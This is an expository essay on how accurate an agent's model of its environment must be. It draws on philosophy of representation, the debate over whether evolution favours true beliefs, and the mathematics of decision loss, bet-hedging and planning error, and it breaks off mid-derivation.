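# How accurate must an adaptive agent's model of its environment be?

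## What it means for a model to be accurate

An adaptive agent is a system that adjusts its behaviour in response to the effects of that behaviour. Animals, people, firms and some machines are examples. An agent's environment is everything outside it that affects how its actions turn out, and its model is the set of internal states that vary with states of the environment and guide its behaviour. Philosophers have long asked how accurate that model must be, and the question is still debated in biology, psychology and economics. Many people find it obvious that an animal with a badly wrong picture of its surroundings would soon die, so the survivors must see things roughly as they are. Others reply that survival depends only on useful behaviour, and that a crude or slanted picture can produce useful behaviour with fewer resources than a true one. The two sides often argue without defining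 "accurate", which can refer to at least five different properties.

### Agents, models and reflexes

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing for agency by asking whether a system would change how it chooses actions if those actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, the mouse would go left once it had time to learn this. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

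A thermostat by itself fails the test, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But engineers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. By the same reasoning, a species with fixed reflexes can adapt through natural selection even if no individual animal learns anything.

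Whether a reflex involves a model at all is disputed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a programmer could write a perfect predictor of tic-tac-toe positions as a table with an entry for every sequence of moves, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table contains a model of the game. In their view, a system contains a model if a simple function turns its internal states into a simplified image of the world, as when a robot vacuum cleaner's internal states give its position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough one could extract a floor plan from almost anything that carried the information. They also count a model as learned only if no equally simple function could get the same image directly from the raw input.

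Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, distinguish using a model from reacting by comparing two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. The city controls the first walker's turns, while a stored map controls much of what the second does. An agent can also use a map to work through events before they happen or while away from them, which it cannot do by reacting. In rats, hippocampal cells that respond to particular places sometimes fire in sequence while the animal sleeps or plans, and the sequences correspond to routes it could take.

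On this view, the thermostat has a detector but no model. Its sensor is a strip of two metals that bends with temperature. The strip's shapes do resemble the temperatures in structure, since the shape for 33 °C is closer to the shape for 34 °C than to the one for 17 °C. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski ask what would happen if someone scrambled that order, so that 33 °C produced a shape close to the one for 17 °C. The thermostat would work as before as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly, whereas someone using a map scrambled in the same way would get lost.

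The strip still counts as a model in the broad sense of the opening paragraph, since its states vary with the room and guide what the furnace does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes a middle position and describes the thermostat's model as implicit in its design. There may be no correct place to draw the line between model and non-model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which shrinks every dimension by the same factor of about a hundred. They go on to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, then a Mercator map, then a subway map on which only the connections are valid, and find no natural boundary. Where the line is drawn still matters, because the claim that survival requires a model is stronger if a model must be something like a map than if the strip counts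 as one.

### Five kinds of accuracy on one subway map

A typical subway map is accurate about which stations are on each line and what order they come in. Its distances are inaccurate, because it straightens curves and shows the crowded centre at a larger scale than the suburbs.

One way to measure the accuracy of a model, such as a metro map, is to turn it into a list of statements and count the true ones. "The red line stops at the museum and then at the harbour" is true. "The museum is as far from the harbour as the airport is from the stadium" may be false. This treats accuracy as truth of belief, and each statement is either true or false. A map that contains false statements still represents the metro. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) says that any theory of scientific representation must distinguish misrepresenting a target from failing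 to represent it.

Accuracy can also mean preserved structure. Two structures are isomorphic when each item in one has exactly one partner in the other, and a relation holds among items on one side if and only if the matching relation holds among their partners. A homomorphism is weaker, because it lets several items share a partner. Write δ for the operation that combines items in the original, δ′ for the one that combines items in the model, and h for the translation from original to model. Then h is a homomorphism if

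h(δ(a, b)) = δ′(h(a), h(b)).

Some translations give the same result whether things are combined before or after they are translated. Labelling whole numbers as odd or even is one example, since 3 + 4 = 7 and odd plus even makes odd. The labels discard nearly everything about the numbers, yet adding them never yields a wrong label. Conant and Ashby define the same relation for machines that change state over time. In their definition, letting the world run a step and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then letting the model run a step. A subway map has this property for journeys, though not for lengths. It collapses all the platforms, passages and entrances of a station into one dot, and a ride of one stop still takes the traveller from one dot to the next.

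What a model represents depends on more than its structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pendulum and a certain electric circuit share a mathematical form. This does not make either one a model of the other. An agent's model represents a particular part of the world because of how the model's states arise and how the agent uses them.

Resolution is the number of world states that a model distinguishes. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, treats a perceptual system as a function that assigns one internal state to each world state, which sorts the world states into cells. Only the sorting affects performance, so the names of the cells are arbitrary. A map with a hundred stations, for example, sorts a city into a hundred places. Removing a suburban branch lowers the resolution, although every remaining statement on the map is as true as before. At the upper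 limit, no two world states share a cell, which Dalla Riva calls full veridicality ("veridical" means matching the world in some stated respect).

Bias is a systematic error in one direction. Estimates can also be inconsistent, and either fault can occur without the other. A visitor who judges walks in the centre by the scale of the suburbs may think a 400-metre walk is a kilometre long, and will make the same kind of mistake at every central station. Someone who guesses 200 metres one day and 600 the next for the same walk is wrong by 200 metres each time but has no bias, because the errors cancel on average.

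The last kind of accuracy concerns the passenger's expectations, since the printed map contains no probabilities. Someone who believes that the train is late one day in ten, when it is late three days in ten, has the wrong probability, though you can't prove this from a single day. Probabilities can be correct and still have poor resolution. Suppose the train is late on 60 percent of rainy days and 15 percent of dry ones, and one day in three is rainy. A passenger who ignores the weather and always expects a 30 percent chance of delay is right on average, but knows less about each day's chance of delay than a passenger who checks for rain.

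A thermostat set to 20 °C has few of these properties and heats the house well. Its switch has two states, one for too cold and one for warm enough. The metal strip that controls the switch bends by amounts that follow the order of temperatures, but the thermostat could work without that. It holds no probabilities, and it has beliefs only in a loose sense. It does need the boundary between its two conditions to be in the right place. If the strip bends as if the room were two degrees warmer than it is, the thermostat will turn the furnace off at 18 °C every time, and the house will be noticeably too cold.

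### Measuring degrees of belief

Few agents observe the state of the world directly. They get evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hypothesis H deserves after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is called the "likelihood", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes as unfortunate. Biologists also use Bayes’ theorem. McNamara, Green and Olsson (2006) explain in *Bayes’ theorem and its applications in animal behaviour* that Bayesian models of animals assume some sort of "prior opinion" about the possible states of the world.

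A bird lands on a bush that may be rich or poor in berries. The bird's prior probability that the bush is rich is 25 percent. A rich bush yields a berry in the first minute 60 percent of the time, and a poor one 20 percent of the time. Out of a hundred such bushes, 25 would be rich, and 15 of those would yield an early berry. The other 75 would be poor, and 15 of those would also yield one. So an early berry should raise the bird's probability that the bush is rich from 25 to 50 percent. A habit of staying longer after an early find could have the same effect without any calculation.

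The rule keeps beliefs consistent with the prior, but a single update cannot correct a bad prior. If half the bushes in the valley are rich, the right answer after one berry is 75 percent, so the estimate of the bird in the example is too low even though it updated correctly. Finding more berries would narrow the gap. A bird with a prior of zero for "rich" would stay at zero whatever it found. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its hypotheses leave out the truth in this way.

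Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far believed probabilities are from true ones. It is the sum over all states of p × log₂(p/q), in bits, where p is the true probability of a state and q is the believed probability. It is zero when the believed probabilities match the true ones. If a bird believes that one of two states has a probability of one in four, and the true probability is one in two, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. The measure is asymmetric, and swapping the true and believed probabilities in this example gives about 0.19 bits. The divergence is infinite if the agent assigns zero probability to a state that can occur.

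Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. It is defined using entropy, the uncertainty in a variable, which is one bit for a fair coin. Suppose half the bushes are rich in berries and leaf colour indicates which kind a bush is with 90 percent reliability. The bird faces one bit of uncertainty before looking and 0.47 bits on average afterwards, so leaf colour carries 0.53 bits about berries. If the signal were reversed, so that the colour that usually meant "rich" meant "poor" nine times out of ten, a bird that still read the colours the old way would be wrong nine times out of ten. The mutual information would still be 0.53 bits, because it depends on how well colour distinguishes the two kinds of bush, not on which colour goes with which kind. High mutual information therefore doesn't prove that the bird's beliefs are true.

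### What counts as success

Neither measure includes any cost. Biologists express costs and benefits as fitness, and one common definition of fitness is the long-run growth rate of a lineage. Because growth compounds, the ordinary average of good and bad generations overstates long-run growth. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, use a population that shrinks to 0.7 of its size in one generation out of three and grows by a factor of 1.2 in the others. The average factor is 1.03, which suggests about 3 percent growth per generation. But three typical generations give 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.008, or less than 0.3 percent growth per generation. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is the product of the growth factors, each raised to the power of its probability. The logarithm of this mean is the long-run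 growth rate.

In the same example, a second habitat is safe, but a population confined to it shrinks by 2 percent every generation. A lineage still grows fastest in the long run if it sends about a fifth of its offspring there, because those offspring reduce its losses in bad generations.

This definition has limits. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, argue that no measure of fitness is correct for every purpose, and that the geometric mean suits large populations and long time horizons. Okabe and colleagues simulated populations of 100 individuals, holding the geometric mean at 0.95 while varying the growth factors that produced it. The share of populations that survived 100 generations still changed. Growing fastest is different from being most likely to survive, and a model of the environment might help more with one than the other.

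### In which respect, for which tasks, against which rivals

A model's accuracy can be judged only for a particular use. A subway map is nearly perfect for a passenger who wants to know where to change trains, but it can be worse than a guess for a visitor deciding whether to walk. In the philosopher Ronald Giere's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, people use models to represent parts of the world for some purpose, and claim a likeness only in certain respects and to certain degrees.

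An animal doesn't state its purposes, but it has tasks, and some matter more than others. In Dalla Riva's example, a raptor that lives by spotting prey should distinguish fine differences in motion but can safely confuse the textures of things that stay still. Dalla Riva calls the standard it meets ecological veridicality, which requires a model to distinguish any two world states whose difference matters to at least one of the agent's tasks. The raptor's vision meets this standard even though it falls far short of full veridicality.

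Judging a model's accuracy also requires a rival model to compare it with. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that closer likeness helps only up to a limit, beyond which a model takes too long to use or fits accidents in past data that will not recur. Bounded rationality, the study of choosing well with little time, memory, data and computing power, deals with such limits. Under natural selection, an animal competes only with the other animals present, never with a perfect observer. If half the bushes are rich, the bird that puts the share at a quarter has a poor model compared with a rival that puts it at 45 percent, but a good one compared with a rival that puts it at 5 percent. If all three would leave the bush at the same moment, the differences in accuracy give none of them an advantage.

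## The argument from survival to true belief

The familiar argument that evolution produces true beliefs assumes that differences in accuracy often change what animals do. It has five steps:

1. An animal's beliefs help to cause its behaviour.
2. Behaviour succeeds more often when the beliefs behind it are true.
3. Success raises fitness.
4. Among the animal's ancestors, some inherited a tendency to form truer beliefs than others did.
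5. So natural selection spread that tendency, and the beliefs of surviving animals are approximately true.

A hominid's belief that a tiger is 30 metres away is approximately true if the tiger is 35 metres away. Animals inherit ways of forming beliefs, such as a kind of eye or a habit of learning, because genes can't encode where a tiger is today. *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (Boudry and Vlerick, 2014) defends a nine-step version of the argument. Its extra steps include the claims that beliefs have a basis in the brain, which selection can act on, and that natural selection is the main force in evolution.

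Darwin was unsure of the conclusion. In a passage that Plantinga quotes in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Darwin confessed to a "horrid doubt" about whether convictions that developed from the minds of lower animals deserve any trust, and asked whether anyone would trust a monkey's convictions.

### Quine, Popper, Millikan and Dennett

W. V. Quine's version is about prediction. *Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) begins with puzzles about what confirms a generalisation. One, from Nelson Goodman, uses the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. Quine attributes this expectation to an inborn sense of which things are alike.

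In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he wrote that our inborn sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, so far as it fits the regularities of nature well enough to make simple predictions succeed. Creatures whose predictions are habitually wrong, he wrote, have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". He also thought that science gradually replaces this inborn sense with a more objective one. For example, a whale looks like a fish, but biologists class it with the mammals.

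Boucher (2020), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, turns Quine's remark about dying creatures into a short deduction. If people's everyday beliefs and inferences had been mostly wrong, the species would not have succeeded. The species did succeed, so those beliefs and inferences are mostly right.

Karl Popper drew a weaker conclusion. He regarded an animal's expectations and a scientist's theories as guesses. Bad guesses are eliminated when they fail, but surviving does not prove the others true. John Wilkins, in *What, however, is the EAAN?* (2012), nevertheless groups him with Darwin and Quine as thinkers whose view of evolution leaves room for reliable beliefs about everyday matters.

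According to Boucher, Ruth Millikan holds that beliefs can have the function of representing the world accurately, even when they are false. She means function in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood, because past hearts pumped blood and this explains why there are hearts today. Something can have a function that it nearly always fails to perform, as with sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although almost none do.

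Daniel Dennett went further and addressed how often beliefs are true. In 2009 he and the psychologist Ryan McKay looked for false beliefs that natural selection might have favoured. The most plausible case they found was people's inflated opinion of themselves and their prospects. In a sentence that Boudry and Vlerick quote, they wrote that survival is the only hard currency of natural selection, but "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

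### Whether beliefs cause behaviour

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga is the best-known critic of the argument. He argues against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He claims that someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has no good reason to trust their own mind. His points about belief and survival are relevant to the five steps whether or not one cares about naturalism.

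An animal that flees predators and finds food needs internal states that track them. Plantinga points out that these need not be beliefs, and bacteria do well without any. Boudry and Vlerick agree, but they deny that an animal that does rely on beliefs could therefore do well with false ones. Most animals live without wings, but a bird with bad wings is in trouble because its ancestors came to depend on flight.

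Brains also use too much energy to be useless. Wilkins and Griffiths note in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains* that the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but accounts for about 20 percent of its oxygen use. If all that tissue brought no benefit, selection would have favoured people with less of it. Plantinga can accept this and still hold that nerve signals alone cause behaviour, and that the content of a belief (what the person believes) has no effect on it. In his comparison, a ball that breaks a window may be a birthday present, but its being a present plays no part in breaking the window. If content likewise has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot favour true content over false.

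Plantinga puts rough numbers on this. Given naturalism and evolution, he sets the probability that content is idle at 0.7, and the probability that minds would be reliable in that case at 0.2. If content does affect behaviour, he allows a probability of 0.9 that minds are reliable. The overall probability is then

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

He calls the idea of a real calculation laughable and offers only vague estimates. Still, the total depends almost entirely on the first estimate, the chance that content is idle. If that were 0.1 instead of 0.7 and the other estimates stayed the same, the total would be 0.83.

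Boudry and Vlerick think the content of a belief cannot be irrelevant to behavior, because content cannot be assigned to brain states arbitrarily. If a prankster swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, the key now labeled "4" still enters a 3, because what a key stands for depends on how it connects to the rest of the machine. They borrow a similar example about beliefs from Stephen Law. If a certain state, together with a strong desire for water, usually makes someone walk five miles south, it is probably the belief that there is water five miles south, and very unlikely to be the belief that there is water five miles north. Exceptions, such as a person whose inner compass runs exactly backwards, are contrived.

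Plantinga has another argument for people who think that having a belief is just having certain brain properties. Those properties produce the same movements whether the belief is true or false, so he estimates the chance that any given belief is true at about one half. With 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters are true would be below 10⁻⁵⁸.

The movements would be the same, but the results would differ. As Boudry and Vlerick note, a hominid who believes that a mushroom is harmless will eat it whether or not he is right, but it will harm him if he is wrong. The estimate of one half also leaves out how animals form their beliefs. Someone who believes that there is a bear in the cave only after seeing tracks outside will use caves more and be bitten less often than someone who believes it at random. Thousands of beliefs also depend on the same pair of eyes, so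 their chances of being true are not independent. If the eyes work well, most of those beliefs will be true.

### Paul and the tiger

Plantinga's most famous example supposes that the content of beliefs does affect behaviour. People act on beliefs and desires together, so a false belief and an odd desire can produce the same action as a true belief and a normal desire. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, meets a hungry tiger and runs away. Perhaps he thinks it is dangerous and wants to live. But he might want to be eaten, think this tiger is unlikely to eat him, and run off to look for one that will. He might think the tiger is a friendly cat and that the best way to pet it is to run away. Or he might think the tiger's appearance is the starting signal for a 1,600-metre race that he wants to win.

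Any of these pairs of belief and desire will save Paul once. But he has to reuse the same beliefs and desires in new combinations, and then the odd ones will lead him into mistakes. If he wants to be eaten, he will welcome a crocodile that seems more likely than the tiger to eat him. If he thinks that running away is how to pet an animal, he will never tame a puppy. If he thinks he is in a race, he may stop after 1,600 metres with the tiger still behind him, and he will run straight at the tiger if the finishing line is beyond it.

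One could rescue Paul by giving him more false beliefs, such as the belief that crocodiles never eat anyone. Each new belief would have to work with everything else he believes and wants. If he has 20 beliefs about animals and 10 desires, any of 200 pairs might guide an action. With true beliefs and ordinary desires, the same 30 items work in all 200 pairs. A false belief that suits one desire will usually cause trouble with others, so Paul would need many errors that happen to cancel out in every situation he meets.

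Plantinga admits that it is harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false than how one could, but he answers that Paul's errors could be systematic. Paul might think that all the plants and animals around him are witches, and believe that one witch has stripes and bites and that another grows sweet berries. Nearly everything he believes would be false, yet he would still avoid the tiger and pick the berries.

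New combinations don't expose Paul's error, because it is the same everywhere and affects none of his choices. But his model, like the subway map, preserves structure, since each of his witches corresponds to a real animal or plant, and the one that bites corresponds to the tiger. The error is harmless only while he draws no practical conclusions from it. If he decides that witches spare people who flatter them, he will stop to flatter the tiger. So the claim that true beliefs bring success is most plausible for the parts of a model that an animal combines and acts on, and it is a better argument for accurate structure than for literal truth.

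Paul's wish to be eaten is also a problem for the step from success to fitness. If he had that wish, true beliefs about tigers would help him fulfill it, and he would die without having any more offspring. True beliefs raise fitness only in animals whose desires roughly suit their survival. Such animals are common because selection acts on desires as well as beliefs, but their having suitable desires is an extra assumption in the argument.

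### Behaviour before truth

In a 1987 passage that Plantinga quotes, the philosopher Patricia Churchland writes that a nervous system serves feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing, and that its main function is to get the body where it should be. She argues that a fancier way of representing the world is an advantage only if it suits the animal's way of life and improves its chances of survival, and concludes that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". Stephen Stich similarly writes in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success".

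Wilkins and Griffiths think that contrasting true belief with fitness confuses a means with an end. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a leg. It is sensible to ask whether the habit spread because it is silent and doesn't attract predators, or because other frogs can see it where rushing water drowns out calls. Noise is probably the reason, since leg-waving evolved several times in species that live by noisy streams. But it would make no sense to ask whether leg-waving spread because it works in noise or because it raises fitness, since working in noise is how it raises fitness. Forming true beliefs may likewise be a means of raising fitness.

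Tyler Burge, another philosopher, objects that accuracy by itself does not help an animal. An animal that sees a predator and stands still gains nothing from having seen it. Burge concludes that the biological function of a predator detector is to start the escape, and that accuracy is not a biological function. Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, agrees that accuracy has no benefit by itself, but thinks Burge is wrong to require that of a biological function. Only survival and reproduction could meet that requirement. Pumping blood helps an animal only through its further effects, yet biologists still call it the function of the heart.

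Churchland's condition still holds despite these replies. True beliefs can increase an animal's fitness, but only if they are about things that affect its life.

### Stich's doubts about selection

Jerry Fodor claimed in 1981 that natural selection guarantees that organisms either know the elements of logic or die. Boucher lists him with Quine, Dennett and Millikan among the philosophers who think that evolution gives people a reason to trust their everyday beliefs. Stich denied that there was any such guarantee.

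He argues in part that selection need not produce the best possible way of reasoning. A better way may never arise by mutation, and chance can spread a worse one. People may also get much of their reasoning from their culture rather than their genes. These points weaken but don't disprove the assumption that more accurate variants were available and spread. That assumption is easier to accept for eyesight, which animals have used for hundreds of millions of years, than for reasoning about probabilities.

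Stich also argued that the fittest system may be unreliable. His best-known example comes from John Garcia, who gave rats food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste afterward, although the food had not harmed them. Wild rats fall ill for many reasons, so a rat that always blames the last new food may well be wrong more often than right. But the habit takes little effort and prevents some poisonings, and a rat loses little by skipping a harmless food.

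Wilkins and Griffiths can still treat the habit as an adaptation for finding the truth. Energy that an animal uses to form better beliefs is not available for making eggs or sperm or for repairing tissue. In their view, an animal does best to get as much relevant truth as it can given these other needs, and to accept the error that remains. Such errors are compatible with an adaptation for truth, just as rabbits evolved to escape predators even though foxes catch some of them.

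Boucher accepts this reply but thinks it means the defenders must give up their conclusion. If the rat's habit is an adaptation for finding the truth, then a system can have that function and still be wrong most of the time, just as most sperm in Millikan's example never fertilize an egg. The survival argument was meant to show that beliefs are mostly true, but it supports only the weaker claim that everyday beliefs come from systems whose function is to get things right. One would have to measure their success rate separately for each species and each kind of belief.

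Boucher prefers to start from the ordinary conviction that tables and trees exist, and then use evolution to explain why people perceive them so well. Plantinga complains that nobody can prove that human minds are reliable, because the attempt would rely on a human mind. He quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking the man himself. Boucher's approach avoids this complaint because an explanation of why people perceive trees well does not also have to prove that they do.

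### Selection compares rivals

Creatures with false beliefs can often survive if they are less wrong than their rivals, although Quine's remark about dying creatures suggests that false beliefs are fatal. Suppose that hunters have to judge which of five valleys holds the herd, and that each inherits one of three ways of judging, which are right 25, 30 and 40 percent of the time. If all three require the same resources, the most accurate one will tend to spread, even though it is wrong 60 percent of the time, because it is still right twice as often as a random guess and more often than the other two.

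Suppose that a fourth way is right 60 percent of the time but needs a larger brain. If the brain uses more food than the extra hunting brings in, hunters who have it will leave fewer descendants. If no mutation ever produces such a brain, the hunters will keep being wrong on most days for as long as the herd feeds them. How true their beliefs become depends on which alternatives arise and how much food greater accuracy requires.

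An accurate agent can also do worse than a rival that responds directly to benefits. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) studies this possibility with evolutionary game theory.

### From predators to metaphysics

Selection can improve only beliefs that affect survival and reproduction. Plantinga points out that hardly anyone needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and have children. According to Boucher, Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that selection could explain practical, everyday knowledge but not science, mathematics or philosophy. He concluded that some kind of spirit must have intervened.

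Wilkins and Griffiths ask whether the truth of each kind of belief helps to explain its evolutionary success. They call such a link a "Milvian bridge", after the battle of 312 AD that Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. Beliefs about ordinary objects and other people have this link. For example, someone who acts as if there is a river ahead will do well if there is one and waste effort if there isn't. Beliefs about quantum particles lack the link because they had no effect on whether our ancestors survived.

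The argument from survival supports science only indirectly. It gives us reason to trust everyday perception and reasoning, which people can use to check scientific methods and data. Boudry and Vlerick add that scientists work together across generations, using mathematics and instruments that extend what a single mind can do. The results often contradict inherited intuitions. For example, most people find it natural to think that each species has a fixed essence, but according to Darwin's theory, species have no such essence.

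Wilkins and Griffiths find no such link for religious beliefs. On some leading theories, religion spread because it holds groups together, and on others it is a side effect of a tendency to see agents behind events. Neither explanation depends on the beliefs being true. They conclude much the same about morality, but only on the view that moral judgements describe objective facts. They add that this does not show that the beliefs are false, since there may be independent reasons for a belief that has an evolutionary explanation.

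In *Did natural selection select for true religious beliefs?* (2020), Van Eyghen and Bennett take opposite sides on this question. Van Eyghen argues that if there is a spiritual world, true beliefs about it will help people deal with it, as true beliefs about the landscape help them find their way. But selection would favour those beliefs only if dealing successfully with the spiritual world also affected how many descendants people leave, which is much harder to show than it is for dealing successfully with rivers and tigers.

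Survival gives us even less reason to expect true beliefs in metaphysics, the study of what exists at the most basic level. The physicist Arthur Eddington contrasted the solid writing table of common sense with the table of physics, which is mostly empty space. Someone who believes the table is solid throughout and someone who believes it is nearly empty but resists pressure will both lean on it and put their cups on it, so the difference in their beliefs won't affect how many children they have.

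## What an error in the model costs

When a false belief changes an agent's behaviour, the loss depends on the decision as well as on the size of the error. The loss is measured as regret, the payoff the agent gives up by acting on its own model instead of the true one.

Let p stand for the true probabilities and q for the ones the agent believes. Write U(a, p) for the average payoff of action a when the true probabilities are p, and a(q) for the action that looks best to an agent who believes q. Then

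regret = U(a(p), p) − U(a(q), p).

Both terms use the true probabilities, because those determine what the agent gets on average. Regret is never negative, since a(p) is by definition the best action for p. It also leaves out luck, so an agent with a true model that takes a good gamble and loses has no regret in this sense.

### A choice between two patches

A forager can visit a risky patch, which yields 10 units of food with probability p and otherwise nothing, or a safe patch, which always yields 4. The risky patch yields 10p units on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.4.

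Suppose p is 0.7. A forager who believes it is 0.39 goes to the safe patch and gets 4 instead of an average of 7, losing 3 a visit. A forager who believes it is 0.41 is almost as wrong but goes to the other patch and loses nothing. A forager who believes it is 0 loses the same 3 a visit as the one who believes it is 0.39.

Now suppose p is 0.45. The forager who believes it is 0.39 is off by only 0.06 and still goes to the wrong patch, but loses just 0.5 a visit. One who believes it is 0.99 is off by 0.54 and loses nothing. A forager whose belief is on the wrong side of 0.4 loses the difference between 10p and 4 on each visit. This loss can't exceed ten times the error in the belief, because 0.4 lies between the belief and the true value, so a small error never causes a large loss here.

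*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on machine-learning agents, proves a similar result for any number of options. Suppose the agent's estimate of each option's value is off by at most e. The agent can underrate the best option by at most e and overrate the option it picks by at most e, so it loses at most 2e. If the best option beats the next best by more than 2e, the agent loses nothing. For example, if two patches average 7 and 4, a forager whose estimates are off by at most 1.4 always picks the better patch.

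Some decisions have no threshold, so even a small error does some harm. A bird that lays its eggs a little early or late, for example, does a little worse. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* models the loss in such choices as a constant K times the square of the distance from the best date, so the loss is K for an error of one day and 4K for two days. The average loss is K times the variance in the best date that remains after the bird uses its cue, such as the temperature in March. If the cue has a correlation of 0.8 with the best date, 36 percent of the variance remains. If the climate then shifts so that the old response to the cue makes every bird three days late, the average loss rises by 9K.

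### Dividing offspring between wet and dry years

The forager's food adds up from visit to visit, but a lineage grows by multiplication, as does reinvested money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a noisy private wire while he can still bet at even money. Betting everything on the team the wire names each time gives the highest average capital, but it ruins him the first time the wire is wrong, which will happen eventually. If the wire is right nine times out of ten, his capital grows fastest in the long run when he bets 90 percent of it on the team the wire names and 10 percent on the other.

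Kelly contrasts him with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but never reinvest his winnings. This second gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. Like the choice of patch, his decision changes only when an error crosses a threshold, so a modest error in his probabilities will usually cost him nothing.

Bergstrom and Lachmann, in a preprint of *The fitness value of information*, apply the same mathematics to organisms that live for one year. Suppose a year is wet with probability p. Offspring of the wet type leave w descendants each in a wet year and die in a dry one. Offspring of the dry type leave d descendants each in a dry year and die in a wet one. A lineage can hedge its bets by producing both types, much as some desert plants spread the germination of their seeds over several years. If a share x of its offspring are of the wet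 type, the lineage grows by a factor of wx in wet years and d(1 − x) in dry ones. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm:

g(x) = p ln(wx) + (1 − p) ln(d(1 − x)).

The slope of this function is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is zero only when x equals p. The lineage therefore grows fastest if its share of wet types matches the true share of wet years. A lineage that acts on a belief q will choose x = q instead, and its growth rate falls short by

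g(p) − g(q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The numbers of descendants, w and d, cancel out, leaving exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and believed probabilities. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

If the true probability of a wet year is 0.7 and the belief is 0.6, the loss is 0.0216 nats, or about 2 percent of growth per generation. That would be hard to notice over one generation, but after 100 generations a rival lineage with the true belief will typically be about 8.7 times as large, if the two started out equal. Any error reduces long-run growth, though small errors reduce it only slightly. With a belief of 0.65, the loss is 0.0056 nats, about a quarter of the loss at 0.6. With a belief of 0, the lineage has no wet types and dies out in the first wet year.

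The result depends on all offspring having the same weather. Bergstrom and Lachmann distinguish risks such as drought, which affect a whole population at once, from risks such as predation, which mostly affect one animal at a time. If each offspring independently met wet or dry conditions, a large lineage would grow at the ordinary average rate. It would then do best to produce only the type with the higher average, so the best choice would again switch at a threshold.

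The result also weakens when the unsuited type partly survives. Suppose an unsuited offspring leaves half as many descendants as a suited one. The best share of wet types is then 3p − 1, so hedging makes sense only if p is between one third and two thirds. Above that range the lineage should produce only wet types, and below it only dry ones. If the true and believed values of p both lie inside the range, the loss is still exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both lie beyond the same end, the loss is zero.

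A true probability of 0.7 is just outside the range, so the lineage should produce only wet types. A lineage whose model gives 0.6 makes a fifth of its offspring dry types and loses 0.019 nats a generation, slightly less than before. A lineage whose model gives 0.99 loses nothing. But if the unsuited type always dies, a lineage with that 0.99 model loses 0.78 nats a generation, so its size relative to an accurate rival's falls by more than half every generation.

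The range of probabilities for which hedging makes sense shrinks as the unsuited type leaves more descendants. If it leaves 90 percent as many as the suited type, the range is only about 0.47 to 0.53. The lineage then has nearly the same problem as the forager, and most errors in its beliefs do no harm.

### Long plans

An error in the model has more chances to do harm when a plan has many steps. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. The lemma limits how far a plan's value, as estimated with the model, can be from its true value.

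Suppose each step pays a reward r(s) between 0 and R, depending on the state s. A reward one step later counts for a fraction γ (gamma) as much, so the value V(s) of following the plan from state s is at most R/(1 − γ). The model has the rewards right but gets the probabilities of the next state slightly wrong. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest total error at any state, found by adding up the absolute differences between the true probabilities P and the model's probabilities P̂. The true value and the model's value satisfy

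V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′),

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′),

where the sums run over all possible next states s′. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

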